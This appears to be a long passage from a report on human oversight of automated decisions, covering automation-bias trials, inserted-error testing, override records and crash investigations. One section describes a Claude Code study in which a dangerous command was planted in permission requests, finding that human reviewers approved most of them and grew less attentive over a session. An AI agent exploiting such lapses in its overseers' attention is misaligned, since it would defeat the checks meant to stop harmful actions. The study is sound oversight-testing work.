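AI errors can also mislead doctors who choose whether to consult the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into some of the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*,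 about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

This design isolates the effect of wrong advice better than the crossover studies do, because both groups had the same cases and only the advice differed. In the crossover studies, the cases that the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people.

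### Remedies

Explanations are the remedy designers use most often, but the evidence for them is weak. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) summarises a randomised study with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. A standard AI improved their diagnoses, and a systematically biased one made them worse. Images meant to explain the AI's output did not reduce the harm from the biased AI.

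Fluent explanations can make some users less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues gave 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions with different kinds of explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in August 2026, reports that explanations from a large language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice.

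If both figures are percentage points, laypeople benefit on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34). Many systems would exceed that rate. But adding such explanations could raise a benefits office's overall accuracy while making its caseworkers worse at catching the remaining errors.

A confidence display might help people decide when to doubt an AI's advice. In the knee experiment, clinicians saw a confidence level and a coloured indicator next to each diagnosis, and the researchers had told them not to trust low-confidence diagnoses. The AI still misled them more often when the displayed confidence was only 25%. These scans may have been hard for the clinicians too, and a low confidence level warns them that the AI may be wrong without giving them the right diagnosis.

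Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with the display they tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups, and each doctor assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average ratings of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

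That is the best result for any remedy here, though the interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter much. The trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the result. The light also depends on whether other models can recognise the mistake. They may spot an error a researcher has planted more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, because models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors. The light could then be green for a wrong answer.

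Designers can also hide advice that is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee study calculated what would have happened if the AI had shown no diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans. Cases of automation bias would have fallen from 132 to 77, and useful corrections only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen by less, from 290 to 265. The calculation assumes that clinicians would have diagnosed those scans as they did in the round without AI.

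*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions and others saw only a selection. Withholding some predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but clinicians more often missed a condition that was present (a false negative). They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did when their aid gave no alert. A benefits office that hid uncertain recommendations would need to tell its caseworkers why a field was empty and check whether they examined those claims more closely.

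Deciding before seeing the advice seems to make people more independent. In the dermatology study, both doctors and laypeople deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first, according to Columbia University. Deference among doctors was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The result supports the EDPS's suggestion that operators record their own judgement before seeing the system's. In the experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer first were less accurate, which is consistent with this result because people who defer less also reject more good advice. Answering first suits an office whose main worry is that caseworkers will accept wrong recommendations they could have recognised.

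Giving pathology experts more time did not make automation bias rarer in a study by Rosbach and colleagues. The rate was about 7% with and without time pressure, although time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These comparisons rest on few cases, since AI advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times in 560 assessments and corrected a wrong one 29 times.

In three studies, people remained open to an AI's influence despite warnings or training. The JRC warned people about its discriminatory AI, the knee researchers showed clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, and the 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course. None of these studies had a comparison group that used the same AI without the warning or training, so all three measures may have helped somewhat. Still, a provider cannot treat a warning as proof of effective oversight. The knee clinicians knew that the AI made mistakes,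 which is close to the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act calls for, and they still did not notice when it misled them.

Changing what people check may be more effective than changing what they believe. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions was affected by how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. It concluded that organisations need to consider both working conditions and the design of the tool.

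### Differences between users

The knee experiment included sports medicine specialists and trainees, as well as orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training. Each clinician read the same 200 scans.

| | Specialists | Trainees | Other clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Wrong diagnoses the AI corrected, per person | 4.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 |
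| Right diagnoses the AI overturned, per person | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The AI's advice misled clinicians without specialist training almost three times as often as it misled specialists, and it corrected their mistakes about eight times as often. Hospitals therefore stand to gain the most diagnostic accuracy by giving the AI to non-specialists, but specialists are the better choice for catching its errors. These aims conflict when a hospital buys the AI because it has too few specialists.

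*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

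These experienced radiologists did much worse than the primary care doctors in the dermatology study, whose accuracy held steady. The run of ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists less vigilant, and choosing a category on a standard rating scale leaves more room for doubt than recognising an obvious disease. The rule that experts resist bad advice is therefore too simple to rely on in certification.

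Experts can also lose their advantage when the AI is good. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, but benefited from a lower-quality one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If the effect is general, an office might need to retest even its best caseworkers after a provider improves the system.

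The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors if they viewed AI favourably or if correcting them took extra effort. An office has more control over the effort than over users' attitudes. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification, caseworkers will probably let more errors through.

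The effect of experience with AI is less clear. The doctors with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable, but they may have had little practice with wrong recommendations. At Jobindex, recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations produced increasingly fair lists over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that these recruiters may have learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. However, the AI's recommendations for those vacancies also became fairer, although nobody retrained the model, so changes in the CV database or in the mix of vacancies may explain part of the improvement.

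Because of these differences, testing oversight with one group of users does not show that another group can oversee the same product effectively. In the dermatology study, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, despite having clinical knowledge. Its lead author, Orson Xu, told MIT that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". If a provider tests its benefits system on senior caseworkers, an office that gives the system to new recruits cannot assume that they will catch as many errors. The provider would have to test the system on the least experienced people it allows to oversee it, or restrict who may do so.

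### From short tasks to months of work

Most of these experiments took each participant a few hours at most, and they presented errors far more often than a good system would. ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in three of the six cases in the traffic-light trial, and the AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The lung pathology trial used the AI's own errors, which occurred in about one in 44 diagnoses. A high error rate gives researchers enough wrong advice to study, but participants who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than a caseworker who has just approved 200 correct recommendations.

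Other features of experiments could make people look worse than they are at work. Misdiagnosing a fictitious patient harms nobody, and people paid per task online benefit from finishing quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work, which included all four that found no automation bias. Because experiments can distort performance in either direction, an office cannot predict its own detection rate simply by adjusting a laboratory rate up or down.

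Fixed written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used static text or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor is still asking questions when the advice arrives. An early suggestion could change which questions she asks and so keep her from finding evidence against it. An experiment that gives every participant the same complete file cannot detect this effect.

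*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that checked for signs of over-reliance. The researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but it is little evidence about whether they would have noticed a mistake, because the comparison did not depend on the chatbot being wrong.

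Short experiments also cannot show how a remedy's effect wears off. A doctor may pay attention to a new traffic light for six cases, but after a thousand green lights she may stop looking at it, or stop reading the recommendations marked green. Short experiments cannot show whether people lose the skill to judge cases unaided either, because that takes months or years of relying on a system.

An office could study some of these effects with a randomised trial during its ordinary work. For six months, it might randomly assign half of its caseworkers to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and have senior colleagues recheck a random sample of claims from both groups. Comparing the first month with the sixth would show whether any benefit lasted. The trial would need many claims, since few recommendations would be wrong, and the office would have to keep its other settings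 unchanged throughout.

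## Tests that insert known errors

To measure how many of an AI system's errors caseworkers catch, an office first has to find those errors. A good system makes few, so a senior colleague may have to recheck hundreds of claims to find a handful. A tester can avoid this by inserting known wrong outputs among the real ones. The share of these inserted errors that a caseworker rejects is an estimate of her detection rate.

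A tester can, for example, take a claim that the office has already decided correctly, change the recommendation from an award to a refusal by counting a one-off back payment as monthly income, and put the file in the caseworker's queue. To test for omission errors, the tester can remove a warning that the system would normally show. A caseworker who approves everything in ordinary work may be careless or may have had nothing to reject, and inserted errors help to tell which. The draft European standard's heading on automation bias testing does not specify a method, but inserting known errors is an obvious candidate.

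### A test copy or live work

Under guidance from Spain's AESIA, the provider builds a forced-error mode into the system, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later to train staff. In the agency's family aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. Having to enter the amount makes the test stricter, because an official who rejects a proposal on a hunch will probably not know what the right amount is.

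AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, with data and cases like those in real use, because a deliberate mistake in a live system could lead to a real one.

Airports test security officers, known as screeners, during live work with threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport where the system projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. The records covered 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projections.

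Live insertion is safe at an airport because the projected bomb exists only on the screen. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal that the caseworker signs would become a real letter. To prevent this, the office would have to hold her decision, restore the original recommendation and have someone decide the claim again. If the refusal went out anyway, the test would deprive a family of money. Fictitious claimants would avoid this risk, but a caseworker who looked one up in the tax records would find no record and realise it was a test.

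People usually know they are being tested when they work on a test copy, and may read more carefully than they normally do. A test copy therefore shows whether a caseworker can recognise an error, while inserting errors into live work shows whether she does so in practice. If she catches errors on the copy but misses them at work, more training is unlikely to help, and the office should look at her workload.

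The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is less restrictive than AESIA. Its *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information, and does not limit them to test environments. A sensible compromise for a benefits office would be to start on a copy and insert errors into live work only after showing that it can intercept them.

Threats projected during live insertion can look artificial, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found that the screeners caught misaligned threats more easily. The flaw affected about one image in six, so its overall effect was small. Riz à Porta et al. estimate that without it the airport's miss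 rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Artificial-looking images were much more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray than onto a packed bag. A tester in the benefits office should choose files in which the planted mistake is plausible, perhaps by reusing errors that came to light on appeal.

Buser and colleagues compared the projections with covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. But they caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. Inserted errors can therefore show which screeners are better at catching threats, or whether an airport is improving, but they can also overstate how many real threats the airport would catch.

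Screeners may also get used to the images. The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. They also cite a concern that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection.

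### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Live testing is easier if the tester can change what a person sees without changing what the system does. Anthropic did this in a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can ask the user to approve each command before running it, or run in "auto mode", where an automated check reviews commands instead. In ordinary use people approve nearly every request, but most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show whether anyone is reading them.

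Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous, because only the text had changed.

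The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the check. They would have caught about 16 if they had been equally likely to catch commands the check blocked and commands it missed. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch. Combining the testers' rejections with the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In practice, a person who saw only the few commands that a check was unsure about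 might read them more carefully than these testers did.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Airport screeners show a similar decline. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of projected threats in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

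Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it did not, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts on their attention.

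With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but how well it applies to other developers is much less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work may look routine. Both conditions could have made the commands easier to catch, and the study does not show whether this outweighed any carelessness.

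Anthropic also makes the product and used the result to support making auto mode the default. The study reports no false rejection rate for either the testers or the automated check. It is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among many harmless ones, but weaker evidence about how much better the check is, because that also depends on how much harmless work the check blocks.

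### Why people miss rare errors

The testers had little reason to expect a dangerous command, and rarity itself makes people more likely to miss things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

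*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found no reliable change in sensitivity (d′) when targets were rare, but people raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before reporting a target. The average shift in threshold was large, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

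Raising the threshold is partly reasonable, because the rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence an overseer should require before rejecting an output. The signal detection model gives the following rates for caseworker A from the earlier example, who has a d′ of 2.1 and uses the threshold that minimises her total mistakes at each error rate.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
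|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 15% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.06% |

She is equally skilled in every row. If an evaluator tested her with wrong recommendations in half of the files, she would catch 85% of them, but in an office where 1% of recommendations are wrong, she would catch only 13%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real people do not adjust their thresholds this precisely and reading a benefits file is not the same as searching an image. They show why a test should report d′ as well as the detection rate, since d′ is more likely to carry over to a workplace where errors are rarer. If missed errors do more harm than false rejections, she should use a lower threshold than the table assumes.

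Inserting errors also makes errors more common, which can change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a known T among the ordinary ones and told the students afterwards where the known T was.

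The benefit was limited to the inserted target. In another experiment, people searched for a T or an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently inserted letter, which may explain the difference. In an office that inserted only income errors, test scores could therefore rise while caseworkers kept missing unlisted children.

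Other studies give less support for inserting known errors as a remedy. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets to a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A test that makes people more alert does not necessarily improve oversight.

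Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A benefits office could instead give caseworkers feedback only on the inserted errors, but they would then also learn how often the office inserts them.

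Inserted errors distort a test more when real errors are rare. If 60 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, inserting ten more errors hardly changes what the caseworker sees. If only one is wrong, inserting 30 makes errors about 30 times as common as usual, and her detection rate during the test will probably be too high. An office could insert errors permanently, as airports do, so that the test conditions are also the normal working conditions. But if it stopped, it could no longer assume the same detection rate.

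### How many inserted errors a test needs

Suppose the caseworker catches every inserted error in a test. Her true miss rate may still be above zero, because she may have been lucky. If she misses a share m of errors and each error is an independent trial, her chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

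(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Inserted errors, all caught | Estimate from 3/n | Exact upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 29 | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A caseworker who catches five errors out of five could still be missing almost half of all errors. Showing a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 inserted errors caught in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% while 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. If 1% of the 300 claims she reviews each week contain an inserted error, she will see 29 such claims in about ten weeks.

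NASA uses the same number to test people who inspect critical metal parts of spacecraft for cracks. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which an inspector must find all 29 flaws of about the same size in a set that also includes parts without flaws.

The test is hard to pass, even for good inspectors. Someone who finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row. A test that uses 46 flaws and allows one miss gives the same level of assurance. The tester cannot let people retake the 29-flaw test until they pass, because an inspector who finds exactly 90% of flaws has about a 5% chance of passing once, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

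The calculation also assumes that all the errors are equally hard to find. Parker and colleagues criticise an early Space Shuttle programme study for grouping together cracks between 0.017 and 0.178 inches deep. An inspector could find all the deep ones and still miss the shallow ones. Similarly, catching 29 obvious income errors shows little about whether a caseworker would notice a subtle mistake in a custody case. The office should state what kind of error the 90% refers to, and test other kinds separately.

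The early study also included no flawless parts, so it could not measure false alarms. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) adds unflawed parts for this purpose, and its examples limit false calls to 1% with 95% confidence. For yes-or-no decisions, the rule of three implies that meeting this limit requires about 300 correct outputs with no false rejections. The benefits office has plenty of ordinary recommendations to use for this, but someone would first have to confirm that they are correct. Buser and colleagues likewise could not calculate false alarm rates from airport records, because the system only counted how many bags screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or a laptop that the passenger had failed to take out.

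### Many people once or one person many times

Anthropic tested 1,053 people once each, while NASA's test gives one person 29 flaws. Testing many people once each measures a group's average detection rate, which helps show whether a type of oversight works at all. A single trial also avoids making people suspicious, since someone who has seen one planted command may start looking for the next.

A test that inserts one error per person cannot show how detection varies from person to person. The 13.6% detection rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could choose careful reviewers in the first case but would need to change the task in the second. Giving each tester a second dangerous command would help to distinguish the two. If some testers read every prompt, those who caught the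 first command would nearly always catch the second. If everyone read one prompt in seven, they would be no more likely to catch it than the other testers.

Testing one inspector shows whether that person meets the standard but provides little information about her colleagues. NASA therefore either tests every inspector or assumes a flaw size large enough that most properly trained inspectors should find it reliably, which makes individual tests unnecessary. The second approach still requires a study in which several inspectors each examine many flaws. In the early Shuttle study, five to seven inspectors examined 420 cracks with each method.

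An office with six caseworkers could test all of them. A provider that sells its system to hundreds of offices would have to estimate how many overseers meet the standard. If it chose 29 caseworkers at random and each caught 29 out of 29 inserted errors, it could be fairly confident that about 90% of such caseworkers meet the 90% standard, but this would require 841 inserted errors with no misses. A more practical study would allow misses and estimate how detection varies between people and between kinds of error. It could not treat 841 answers from 29 people as answers from 841 people, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

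Comparing individuals takes more data than testing a group. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. As long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projections per screener, depending on the half-year. The number was highest at the end, when most screeners scored so well that it was hard to tell them apart.

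At three inserted errors a week, the caseworker would see only 78 in half a year. Her manager could use her results to check whether she clearly falls short, or combine them with her colleagues' results to track the whole office's performance. Ranking her against her colleagues, or cutting her bonus over a few missed errors, would mostly reward or punish luck.

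## Records and accident investigations from systems in use

Testers can plant errors to see how overseers respond to them. Records of ordinary work cover the faults that systems produce in use, across thousands of decisions and several years, but they rarely show which outputs were wrong.

### Drug alerts and override rates

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn her of a risk, for example that the patient's kidneys are too weak for it. She can change the prescription or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found that doctors often override these alerts.

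The override rate alone doesn't show whether overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings about kidney risks (78.2%) over three years. Reviewers checked the medical records for 289 of these overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly.

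In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them would have been right in 93% of cases. The reviewers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the system's other alerts were probably more useful. Still, a 90% override rate would be close to ideal for these 382 alerts, although it would be alarming for the kidney warnings.

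A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may rarely be wrong or its overseers may be missing most of its errors. The two caseworkers who both overrode 6% showed that a rate close to the system's error rate does not prove skill either.

Differences between users are also hard to interpret. In the kidney study, 40 prescribers received more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 averaged 70%. Frequent alerts may have worn down the first group's attention, or these prescribers may have treated many patients whose kidney problems they already knew about. The most frequent overriders did slightly worse when reviewers checked their decisions, which weakly supports the first explanation.

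An office can resolve the ambiguity by rechecking the overrides and a random sample of the accepted recommendations. Suppose caseworkers accept 1,900 recommendations and override 100. A senior colleague rechecks all 100 overrides and finds that 60 corrected a real error. She then rechecks 200 randomly chosen accepted recommendations and finds four wrong, which suggests about 38 errors among the 1,900. The caseworkers have therefore caught roughly 60 of 98 errors, a detection rate of 61%. The estimate is rough because four errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from under 40% to about 85%. She could not have estimated the rate from the overrides alone.

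### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made it possible to see how staff handled wrong outputs that no one had planted. Since August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline has used a tool that gives each reported family a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator. If a child's predicted risk of having to leave home scores 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

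For a time, some database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Call workers did best when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had good reason to distrust those scores.

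They were less successful with scores that were too high. They declined 43% of the investigations that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all those it marked as mandatory. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of recognising an overestimate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the tool partly because they heard the call itself and could open the government records, which still held the right figures. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators.

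The study counts a score as "correct" if it matches what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. It therefore shows that workers noticed many cases where the tool departed from its own formula, but not whether they would notice when the formula itself misjudged a family. The social workers' later decisions are some independent evidence that the workers using the tool could notice this, though only for families somebody visited.

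The county's totals would have shown none of this. After the tool arrived, workers changed which families they chose for investigation, but they still sent investigators on about 45% of the calls, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

### Colonoscopy without AI

If people who learned a job without AI are better at overseeing it, that advantage lasts only if they keep their skill while using it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study examined how well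 the doctors did when it was off.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it.

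The last row of the table shows that doctors found adenomas less often with the AI on than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. They may have become worse at finding adenomas on their own, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rates both with and without the AI.

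The mix of patients changed during the study because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely anyway if those rates had been high partly by luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

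If AI did cause the fall, that would also affect the interpretation of randomised trials of the technology. A trial in the second period would have shown an improvement, from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, even though doctors had found more before they had AI.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study of clinicians with direct evidence of lost skill. The study closest to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from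 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but after they stopped, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because, for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

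That would help an office that gives up its system for good, but it would help much less in an outage, when caseworkers who used the system yesterday have to decide claims without it today. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study lasted three years, so growing experience could have hidden a decline.

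### Two crashes in hands-free mode

Partly automated cars produce unusually detailed records of people overseeing a machine. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. The driver is on the loop and often has only seconds to intervene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it doesn't regulate carmakers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. In the first, on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles per hour hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered.

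BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways as long as they keep their eyes on the road. A camera on the steering column tracks where they look. The car alerts them if they look away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count.

In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the console, which displayed his navigation, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. In between, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered more than 50 metres during his longest look away. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

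The system had alerted the driver twice in the last 30 seconds, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of those seconds looking away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects a monitoring system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and to reset the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. By that standard, the driver was distracted.

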